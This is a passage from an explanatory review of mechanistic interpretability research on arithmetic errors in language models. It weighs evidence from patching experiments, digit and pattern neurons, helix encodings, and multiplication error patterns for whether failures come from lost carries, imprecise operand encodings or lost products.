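| Not repaired | Not repaired | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Repaired | Not repaired | Right | Wrong | Wrong, unless blurred digits cause the noise |
| Not repaired | Repaired | Right only if the lost digit is further right | Right | Right |
| Repaired | Repaired | Right | Right | Right |

In the second row, the researchers must let the model recalculate the carry from the repaired digits. In the first row, they also need to copy vectors between two failed runs as a control, to check that patching alone does not change the digit. If the digit stays wrong after both repairs, the error probably arises later, when the model converts its result into a token.

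The four repairs do not distinguish between the two carry accounts, but researchers could do so by comparing donors with the same carry and different carry potentials. In the failed sum above, the carry potential at the fourth digit is 1.000097, barely enough for a carry. If the model estimates carries with noise, donors with a potential near 1.5 should repair the digit more reliably than donors near 1.

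An operand repair also has to use layers before the model starts adding. Quirke and colleagues' small addition models compute each column's carry early, at the positions of the question, so vectors copied from the operand positions in a late layer could contain the carry as well as the digits.

A patch can also copy the finished answer digit, which would correct the error whatever its cause. In Satariyan and colleagues' multiplication model, copying vectors from a donor run with a different carry produced the digit implied by that carry in 85% to 95% of cases when the donor had the same total of digit products in that column. The success rate was about 10% when the vectors were averaged over donors that had different totals. But when the totals match, the donor's answer digit is the same digit the patch should produce, so the high success rate could come from copying either the carry or the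 finished digit. The third sum in the first table is a control for this, because its 8 does not depend on a carry.

### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

No one appears to have made all four repairs in a pretrained model, but several studies have changed operand digits or carries separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues used 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers without carries to look for neurons that handle a single digit position. They gave each MLP neuron a Fisher score, which is high if the neuron's activity differs between digit pairs, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3, but varies little among sums that share a pair. Neurons with high scores for the units, tens or hundreds formed the circuit for that position. In Llama 3 8B, the circuits contained about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers.

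They then replaced one circuit's activity during a sum with its activity during a different sum. For example, while the model computed 123 + 456 = 579, they gave its units neurons the activity they have during 123 + 562 = 685. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should become 575. The table shows how often the answer changed exactly as intended over 200 pairs of sums.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
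|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The circuits clearly affect the intended digits, but they are not fully separate. Swapping the units neurons in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points and raised the probability of the intended answer, with only the units digit replaced, by 31. The answer with both the tens and units digits replaced gained 11 points. About 30 points went to answers that no combination of digits from the two sums could produce.

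A further test on Llama 3 8B introduced a carry. While the model worked on 347 + 231 = 578, the activity of its units neurons was replaced with their activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12. The answer should become 582 if these neurons also pass on the carry, and 572 if they do not. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. Replacing the activity of the tens neurons likewise changed the tens digit but mostly left the hundreds digit unchanged. *Modular Arithmetic* concludes that other parts of the model probably handle carries.

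If so, a carry could fail while the digits in each column stay intact, as the carry-propagation account requires. However, the researchers chose the neurons using sums without carries. A neuron that activates only when a column reaches 10 would have been inactive in all of those sums, so they could not have selected it. The swap may have failed to transfer the carry because it left out the neurons that hold it.

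Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. As it prepared the hundreds digit, a group of neurons, mostly in layers 28 to 31, responded specifically to the tens pair, but the researchers found none that did so for the units pair. Without carries, the hundreds digit depends on neither column, so the tens neurons suggest that the model routinely checks one column to the right. This fits the lookahead rule, as does the earlier experiment in which changing Gemma's tens neurons often raised the hundreds digit by one. Swapping Gemma's hundreds circuit raised the probability of the donor's hundreds digit by about 90 points, but that circuit contains 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer, so the swap can't show where the digit is.

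### How well a helix preserves an operand

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the encoding of whole operands. They approximated the vector for a number $a$ by

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. The nine terms are one straight line and four circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps.

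In the main experiment, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, added two numbers between 0 and 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number, then replaced its vector with an approximation of the original number's vector. They measured how much this replacement raised the original answer's logit (the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities). Each figure is an average over 100 pairs of prompts, at the layer where the replacement worked best.

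| Replacement | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| Original vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the original vector's effect, although that vector has 4,096 components. Removing the helix damaged the result about as much as removing the whole vector. GPT-J therefore uses something close to this helix when it adds correctly. Levy and Geva's earlier interventions on digit circles also changed answers, but less reliably.

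A close fit can still be too imprecise for exact arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and got an $R^2$ of 0.997. But adding numbers along that line would give the right answer less than 20% of the time for totals up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Similarly, an average rise in a logit doesn't show that the replacement preserves every digit of every operand.

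The patching experiments used only sums that GPT-J got right, but Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined the 19.5% it got wrong. More than half of the wrong answers were numbers. Of these, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If lost carries caused the low answers, the units digits in those sums should add up to 10 or more unusually often. A statistical test showed no such excess, although there were more than 400 of these errors to test.

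This counts against failed carries as the main cause of GPT-J's errors on short sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the last stage, where the model converts the helix for the total into an answer. GPT-J's logits tend to rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers off by 10 also get high scores. An error at this stage would remain after both repairs in the four-part test. Misreading a tens digit would also produce answers off by 10, whatever the units digits are, so the error pattern does not rule out imprecise encoding.

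### Neurons that recognise ranges and patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models add by combining many simple rules, each held in one neuron, rather than by following a single procedure. They tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems with operands up to 300 and one-token answers. For patching, they used only problems that the models got right.

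Patching each attention head and MLP layer showed which ones affected the answer. For addition in Llama 3 8B, six attention heads and the MLP layers accounted for 97% of the model's performance. Patching individual neurons then showed that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for high performance.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the second operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and another when the total is between 250 and 300. Each neuron raises the scores of several answers, and the correct answer scores highest because many neurons raise its score. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and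 had a smaller effect on other problems.

Nikankin and colleagues list no type of neuron dedicated to carries, but they did not test for a carry circuit, so this is weak evidence that the models lack one. A neuron that responds to a range of totals also takes carries into account, because it has to respond to the carry from the units to distinguish 187 + 62 = 249 from 187 + 63 = 250. If such ranges have blurred edges, errors should be most common near round numbers, much as the noisy-carry account predicts. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this prediction.

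The pattern neurons may also belong to the digit circuits. In a small exploratory analysis, *Modular Arithmetic* found many of the same patterns among its most selective neurons, usually in the circuit for the matching digit. For example, a neuron for totals from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The failed problems matched more pattern neurons on average, so the model did not lack rules for them. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This is consistent with all three accounts, since an imprecisely encoded operand or an uncertain carry could weaken the support.

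### Attempts to switch a carry

In Quirke and colleagues' small addition models, switching only the carry that decides an answer digit changed exactly that digit, while control swaps that left the carry the same did not change it. No single component was necessary, because the models passed the carry along more than one route.

The same kind of experiment has not worked reliably in a pretrained language model. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B as it added numbers of up to six digits while writing out its steps. Dalton paired problems that had opposite carries into one column, choosing them so that switching the carry should change only that column's answer digit. Dalton then replaced the vectors at the eight tokens just before the model calculated the column with those from the paired problem. In 64 test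 pairs, this never produced the complete answer that the switched carry should give.

A second method learned from examples which part of a vector to swap. It succeeded in one of 64 pairs (1.6%) for an early version of the model and eight of 64 (12.5%) for the final version. Probes could still decode the carry from the model's vectors. According to Dalton, no earlier work had found a representation in a language model that changes a digit and its carry correctly together.

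The written steps may explain part of this failure. When Dalton prevented the final version from attending to the sentence that applied a carry, its answers changed only slightly more than when a random sentence was hidden. Also hiding the preceding sentence, which usually calculated the carry, disrupted the answers more than hiding a random pair of sentences. The model can apparently recover a carry from its own text, so it may have done the same after a patch. A model that answers directly has no such text, so Dalton's negative result may not apply to it.

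### From one-token answers to the middle of a long sum

The patching experiments on digit circuits, helices and pattern neurons all used short problems, mostly with one-token answers. The models got nearly all of them right, or the researchers removed the ones they got wrong. For several reasons, the results may not apply to the middle of a ten-digit sum:

- **Finding the digits.** In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found one attention head that copies information from the first operand to the final position and another that does so for the second. Ten-digit operands take up 20 tokens if each digit has its own, and the model needs different ones for each answer digit.
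- **Representing the total.** The largest circle in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix repeats every 100 steps. The fourth digit of a ten-digit answer goes through its full cycle only once every 10 million. GPT-J's number vectors also change abruptly at 100, so it may represent even three-digit numbers differently.
- **Covering the possible answers.** A few thousand neurons can cover totals up to 600 with overlapping ranges. Two ten-digit numbers have about 18 billion possible totals, so a model would need rules that apply to individual columns.
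- **Working in steps.** The models with one-token answers produced every digit at once, while a model with single-digit tokens writes a long answer one digit at a time.

Nikankin and colleagues themselves warn that models with single-digit tokens might work differently, and Bie and colleagues point out that the study covers only answers computed in a single pass.

Some patching experiments have used somewhat longer numbers, but their methods are too coarse to distinguish imprecise number encodings from failed carries. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) replaced one operand's vectors with those for 9999 and measured how much the answer changed. For 5678 + 1234, completely replacing 5678 would raise the answer by 4,321. An error of one in the hundreds digit would change it by 100, only about 2% of that amount. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024)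 patched sums with operands of different lengths, using 1,000 pairs of inputs for each task. But it copied a component's entire activation, which may contain digits of the operands as well as a carry.

Leaving out failed problems can also bias the results. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) patched the units that handle arithmetic in 13 models and found the strongest effect on problems the models answered correctly. A circuit identified from correct answers may therefore play a smaller part in wrong ones. Results also depend on how the altered run is created. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, adding random noise to the input gave different results from replacing its tokens.

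### Why a successful repair may not reveal the cause

Even on a failed ten-digit sum, a patch that restores the right digit would show only that the new vector is enough to change the answer. Suppose the model in the first example passes the carry correctly but encodes an operand digit in the fourth column imprecisely, so that 7 scores slightly higher than 8. A donor with a stronger carry signal might raise 8 above 7 even though the original carry was correct. Patches near the output have the same problem. Wen and colleagues pushed the last layer's vector towards another digit, and doing so can correct an error that arose anywhere before that layer.

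Researchers can check the cause by patching in the opposite direction, copying the suspected vector from the failed run into the donor run, which had the right answer. If the carry vector caused the error, copying it should change the donor's 8 to a 7, while copying the operand vectors should leave the 8 unchanged. If an imprecisely encoded digit in the fourth column caused the error, the reverse should happen. If the error appears only when both are copied, a slightly imprecise digit and a slightly weak carry may have combined to produce it.

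No published study appears to have run the four repairs, or this reverse test, on long operands that a pretrained model added incorrectly. Dalton's experiment covers the carry half of the design but lets the model write out its working. *Modular Arithmetic* makes the operand changes and briefly tests carries, but in three-digit sums the models could already solve.

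## Why multiplication needs an account of its own

A model has to do more work to multiply than to add before it has any carry to pass. Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 five-digit sums, and it got all of them right. They also gave it 100 multiplication problems at each length from one to five digits, and it got 82% right at two digits, 43% at three and 5% at five.

The largest product of two-digit numbers, 99 × 99 = 9801, shows the extra steps:

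| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 81 | 0 | 81 | 1 | 8 |
| Tens | 81 + 81 | 8 | 170 | 0 | 17 |
| Hundreds | 81 | 17 | 98 | 8 | 9 |
| Thousands | none | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

In 99 × 99, the tens column contains two products of 81, which add up to 162. The 8 carried from the units column brings the total to 170, so the tens digit is 0 and 17 is carried to the hundreds column. Adding two numbers never produces a carry larger than 1.

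To write the hundreds digit, a model needs all four digit products, each with the right place value. It could read every operand digit correctly and still fail to compute one of these products, or compute it but fail to retrieve it later. Neither of the two main explanations covers such a *lost product*, because it can happen with correctly read operands and before any carry. In 99 × 99 = 9801, losing one of the two 81s in the tens column changes the answer to 8991. Carrying 16 instead of 17 into the hundreds gives 9701, and misreading the first operand as 89 gives 8811.

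### The noise formula fails on products

In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues tested whether the noisy-carry account extends to multiplication. They gave five small pretrained models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. The set included every pair up to two digits times two and random samples of the longer ones. The prompt was just the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps.

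The noise formula was fitted to Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on two-digit products, with the answer digits grouped by carry potential. The best fit had $\sigma = 0.13$ and $R^2 = -1.74$, which means the formula's squared errors were 2.74 times as large as those of a flat line at the average error rate. Unlike in long sums, the errors did not cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number.

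This result is evidence against a carry estimate with the same amount of noise at every carry potential, but not against every noisy estimate. The carry potential stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers but can reach 17 in a two-digit product. If a model's estimate were typically off by 2%, $\sigma$ would be 0.02 at a potential of 1 and 0.34 at a potential of 17. Errors would then cluster tightly around the small whole numbers and spread out around the large ones, and no single value of $\sigma$ would fit both.

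How Bolton and colleagues calculate the potential may also have hurt the fit. In their 99 × 99 example, they first round the carry from the units down to 8 and get a potential of exactly 17. Wen and colleagues' definition gives 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01. If Bolton and colleagues rounded this way throughout, they would have recorded a potential of 16.99 as 16.9, moving some of the riskiest cases farther from the whole number.

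Errors were still somewhat related to carries. Accuracy was highest for products with no carries, such as 40 × 22 = 880, and lowest for those with carries out of three or more columns, such as 99 × 55 = 5445. The exception was three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers, where very few products have no carries. However, multiplying without carries requires small digits or zeros in the operands. In 40 × 22, two of the four products of digits are zero, so the problem is easier whether models tend to lose carries, products or operand digits.

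### Wrong digits with the right parity

Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B. Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits it wrote, 92.7% matched the correct digit's *parity* (whether it is odd or even). Four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity, so random errors would match it 44.4% of the time.

Each kind of mistake should preserve parity at a different rate. The percentages below come from counting the possible cases for random digits. Bolton and colleagues do not make this comparison.

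| Mistake in a two-digit product | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|
| Carry from the units off by one | 0% |
| Tens digit of an operand misread by one | 44% |
| Carry from the units left out completely | 45% |
| One of the two digit products in the tens column left out | 66% |
| Tens digit of an operand misread by two | 100% |

A carry that is off by one always changes the digit's parity, so it can explain at most 7.3% of this model's wrong tens digits. Lost products would preserve parity more often than chance, because most products of two digits are even, but not often enough to match this model's errors.

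Misreading operand digits by two would preserve parity but change the size of the answer. For two-digit operands, misreading a tens digit by only one makes the product wrong by 26% on average, whereas Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. For misreading to explain these errors, the model would have to misread a digit when computing the tens column but read it correctly when computing the higher columns.

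These errors better fit the scheme described earlier for operand encodings, which combines a rough size with a remainder. A number's units digit and the parity of its tens digit determine its remainder when divided by 20. A model can find the product's remainder from those of the operands without working out a carry. For 37 × 48, the operands leave 17 and 8, whose product is 136, and 136 leaves 16. The correct answer, 1776, also leaves 16. If a model computed this remainder correctly but the answer's size only approximately, its wrong answers would differ from the right one by multiples of 20. For two-digit operands, an error of 20 averages 1.4% of the correct answer, close to the observed figure.

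Bolton and colleagues suggest only that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, and they have not yet looked for representations of either inside the model. If they are right, the model's representation of the result is imprecise, whereas the imprecise-encoding account, as defined here, concerns the operands.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six pretrained models and recovered numbers below 1,000 with over 90% accuracy in most tests. They also report that strengthening the wave pattern in a model's number representations can reduce its arithmetic errors. According to Bolton and colleagues, this intervention acted on the representation of the output and used the correct answer as its target. Its success therefore does not show that the operands were imprecise.

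### Which models show the effect

The parity effect was strong in only one of the five models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma were at chance level. Llama's tokenizer groups up to three digits into one token, but putting spaces between the digits did not produce the effect. Gemma's tokenizer already gives each digit its own token, so tokenization cannot be the whole explanation.

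Bolton and colleagues point out that Llama and Gemma may have been too inaccurate to show the effect. A model that is nearly guessing will match the correct parity only by chance, and Gemma got 0.8% of the longest products right. But Qwen3.5-2B showed the effect despite its low accuracy. It got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits in those products had the right parity. Gemma got 40% of two-digit products right, which is far from guessing, so its errors on those products alone would make a fairer comparison.

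The two smaller Qwen models come close to the 66% expected from lost products. A mixture of other mistakes could produce the same figure, so the match is only a reason to look for lost products inside the models. The more accurate Qwen3.5-0.8B had the weaker effect, which suggests that preserving parity is not just a stage on the way to correct multiplication.

The units column needs a different baseline because three quarters of all products are even and Qwen3.5-2B mostly writes even units digits. By chance, its wrong units digits would have the right parity 79.1% of the time, but they had it 89.8% of the time. In the thousands column, the model did no better than chance.

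Bolton and colleagues found that 64% of errors in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column, the two highest they analysed, were off by one. They attribute these errors to carry noise that builds up from right to left. A slightly wrong estimate of the answer's size would also put a leading digit off by one, for example by turning 29… into 30…. The figures are also based on fewer cases, because only the longer products have these columns.

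### The same four digits in short and long products

In the published counts for Qwen3.5-2B, the tens digit was wrong more often in short problems than in long ones. The model gave about 3,000 wrong answers to the 8,991 shortest problems, which went up to two digits times two digits. It wrote 2,920 wrong tens digits in those problems, an error rate of about 32%, so nearly every wrong answer had a wrong tens digit. In the 8,000 longer problems, it wrote only 622 wrong tens digits, or about 8%.

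The tens digit of a product depends only on the last two digits of each operand, however long the operands are. If the model often misread those digits, or often lost the carry from the units, it should have got the tens digit wrong just as often in the longer products.

Instead, the errors moved to the left. When the model multiplied two three-digit numbers, it got the hundreds digit wrong in 1,670 of 3,000 problems. The hundreds column receives three products of digits, more than any other column. When the numbers have two digits each, the tens column receives the most. This suggests that the model has trouble combining products, but it doesn't explain why the tens digit improved, since that digit still depends on two products. The model may use different methods for short and long operands.

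### Partial products that a model writes down

When a model writes out long multiplication, readers can see which step fails. Each row of the working is a *partial product*, one operand multiplied by a single digit of the other. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the pretrained model Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79. It wrote both rows correctly, 558 and 4340, but gave their sum as 4858 instead of 4898.

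No column in that sum reaches 10, so the model could not have lost a carry. The tens digits are 5 and 4, but the model wrote 5, as if the second row had been 4300. It left out the 4, which it had already written correctly. One example can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that a model can write a partial product correctly and still add it incorrectly.

Deng and colleagues tested whether pretrained models also use partial products when they answer directly. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on two-digit multiplication and then gave them the partial products as separate problems. Accuracy on the partial products from standard long multiplication rose by 4.1 percentage points in Gemma and 40.6 in Llama. Accuracy also rose on those from two other methods, one that multiplies digits in a grid and one that repeatedly doubles an operand.

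When they reversed the experiment and trained the models on the standard partial products, accuracy on complete products fell by 6.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models do not calculate with partial products, because this training did not help and a model would be unlikely to use three methods at once.

The second half of that argument is weaker than it looks, because the methods overlap. A row of long multiplication is the sum of two products in the grid, so a model that improves at one should improve at the other. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the models lack partial products, because practising the rows doesn't teach a model to add them, and training on one kind of problem can make a model worse at another.

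Training on worked solutions raised accuracy from 73% for direct answers to 86% with standard long multiplication, which took three steps, and 98% with the doubling method, which took eight. These gains show that doing everything in one pass is part of the difficulty, but they don't show which part of the calculation fails.

### Where rows overlap in small trained models

The remaining evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic. These models may not work like pretrained ones, but researchers could control exactly what the models learned. Qiu and colleagues trained a one-layer model to multiply five-digit numbers and set some digits of the second operand to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct digits in each column of the answer, with the units as column 0.

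| Nonzero digits of the second operand | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 94 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Units and ten-thousands | 99 | 97 | 95 | 85 | 40 | 29 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Units and tens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 45 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 100 |
| All five | 91 | 40 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 | 100 |

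A five-digit number times one digit has up to six digits. If the second operand's only nonzero digits are the units and the ten-thousands, the first row of long multiplication fills columns 0 to 5 and the second fills columns 4 to 9. The rows overlap only in columns 4 and 5, and accuracy collapsed in those two columns. When the only nonzero digits are the units and the tens, the rows overlap in columns 1 to 5, and accuracy collapsed in all five.

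This is strong evidence against imprecisely encoded operands in this model. It wrote the correct digits on both sides of the overlap, so it must have read both operands well. Carrying was not the main problem either. Multiplying by a single digit already involves carries of up to 8, and the model handled those with at least 94% accuracy in every column. The same architecture also learned to add two five-digit numbers perfectly when it had four attention heads. However, the model could not form two rows and add them in one pass.

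A one-layer model has one round of attention, followed by one MLP. If the MLP forms the products, there is no later layer to add them, so more layers should help. A deeper model got 79.1% of the full five-digit products right, compared with 0% for the one-layer model. When the deeper model wrote the units digit first, it got 99.9% right. Writing the units first made no difference to the one-layer model.

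Writing out partial products does not help if the model still has to add them all at once. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained small models to break a problem such as 983 × 43 into products like 900 × 40 and 80 × 3. The models usually wrote these correctly, with the right number of zeros, but their accuracy on multi-digit multiplication was 0%. They failed mainly on the last line, where they had to add as many as nine numbers without writing running totals.

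### How a successful model stores its products

Bai and colleagues compared their two-layer model that never learned columns 3 to 6 with a second model of the same design that succeeded. They trained the first only on problems and answers, which they call standard fine-tuning, although the model started from random weights.

The other model learned by *implicit chain-of-thought* training, in which the examples at first included written working. For 12 × 34, the working would list 48, then 360, then their running total, 408. At each stage, Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the problem and the answer were left. The model then got 100% of the answers right without writing any steps.

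It does this by storing information about pairs of digits at earlier positions in the text and fetching it later. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the operand digits in columns $i$ and $j$. The hundreds digit of the answer needs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, as well as the lower products that determine the carry. The process has two stages:

1. In the first layer, each attention head reads one digit from each operand. At the position of $b_0$, heads read $a_2$ and $b_0$. At the position of $b_2$, one head reads $a_1$ and $b_1$ while another reads $a_0$ and $b_2$.
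2. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer read those positions. They also read the position of the units digit of the answer, where the first layer has stored the pairs $a_1,b_0$ and $a_0,b_1$.

Each first-layer head outputs a weighted sum of two digit vectors. This sum identifies the pair of digits but is not their product, so a later part of the network, probably the MLP, has to multiply them. The model could fail at any of these steps, by reading the wrong pair, multiplying it incorrectly or not returning to the right position.

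Bai and colleagues changed one operand digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful model, the middle digits responded to all the operand digits that should affect them, but in the model that failed, they responded to only some of those digits. A linear probe could also read each column's total, including the carry, much more accurately from the successful model.

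Imprecise operand encodings are an unlikely explanation for the failure. The model eventually learned column 2, which depends on the three lowest digits of both operands, so it could read those six digits well. Lost products would better explain the missing connections. But failed carries would also weaken the influence of lower digits, because those digits affect the columns further left only through carries.

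Bai and colleagues' remedy, training the model to predict each column's total, is consistent with both explanations. The total includes the digit products and the incoming carry, so the extra training could have fixed either. Training one model to predict only the sum of the digit products, and another to predict only the carry, would show which one was missing.

### Is the long distance to blame?

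Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training fails because the model does not learn to connect distant digits. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that this distance comes from how we present the problem. Wei placed the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with only 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The network learned from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits and then multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 digits.

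However, the grid starts with all the digit products arranged by place value. The network can also repeat its rule as many times as the calculation requires, about $n+2$ times for numbers with $n$ binary digits. Wei's result shows that adding and carrying are easy under those conditions. A language model that answers directly has to form and arrange the products itself, in a fixed number of layers.

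The grid alone was not enough for a transformer. One that Wei trained on the same grid learned to predict a single update perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero when it had to repeat the update on numbers longer than those in training. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Bai and colleagues describe what a transformer must learn when it reads the operands as text, and Wei shows that a different kind of network can avoid the problem.

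### A carry stored as an angle

Satariyan and colleagues studied the carry in a multiplication model they trained with spaces between digits. They suggest that the spaces help because the model predicts each answer digit at the space before it. Without spaces, it predicts each digit at the position of the previous one, so the same vector has to represent one digit and predict the next.

At these spaces, the vectors form a ring. After the fourth layer, the vectors for column 3 are ordered around the ring by incoming carry, from 0 to 30. By the last layer, they are grouped by answer digit instead. The model therefore seems to compute the carry before the digit. Wen and colleagues' probes did not show this sequence in Qwen3-4B's sums.

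To test whether the model uses this information, Satariyan and colleagues took sums of digit products with a carry of 10 into column 3 and replaced the vector at the space with the one from matched examples with a carry of 5. The answer digit changed to match the new carry in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. At other positions, the patch had almost no effect by then. Even with matched examples, the experiment doesn't show whether the vector holds the carry alone or the column's total.

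In other columns, the carry takes a less direct route. The carry into column 4 first had an effect at the space before column 5, the next digit to the left. Patching that space in the middle layers changed the column 4 digit in 36% to 39% of cases, and the effect began to appear at column 4's own space only later. A large carry may therefore have to move between positions before the model can use it, which would create another opportunity for errors.

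This model's remaining errors were almost always off by one, which would not be the case if it had often lost whole digit products. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the carry could be one too high or too low, or that the model could have the right result but represent it slightly inaccurately. In the model's embeddings, the ten digits lie on a circle in numerical order, so a small error in the angle would turn a digit into one of its neighbours.

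A blurred result would produce different errors in Bai and colleagues' successful model. Its last layer arranges the even digits in one pentagon and the odd digits in another, clearly separated from the first. A small error within a pentagon would preserve parity, as most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits do. But the nearest neighbours of 0 on its pentagon are 4 and 6, not 2 and 8. If Qwen3.5-2B arranges digits this way, its wrong tens digits should most often be four steps from the correct one, counting 0 as the digit after 9. If it combines a rough size with a remainder after division by 20, they should most often be two steps away. Researchers could use Bolton and colleagues' data to distinguish these possibilities without access to the model's activations.
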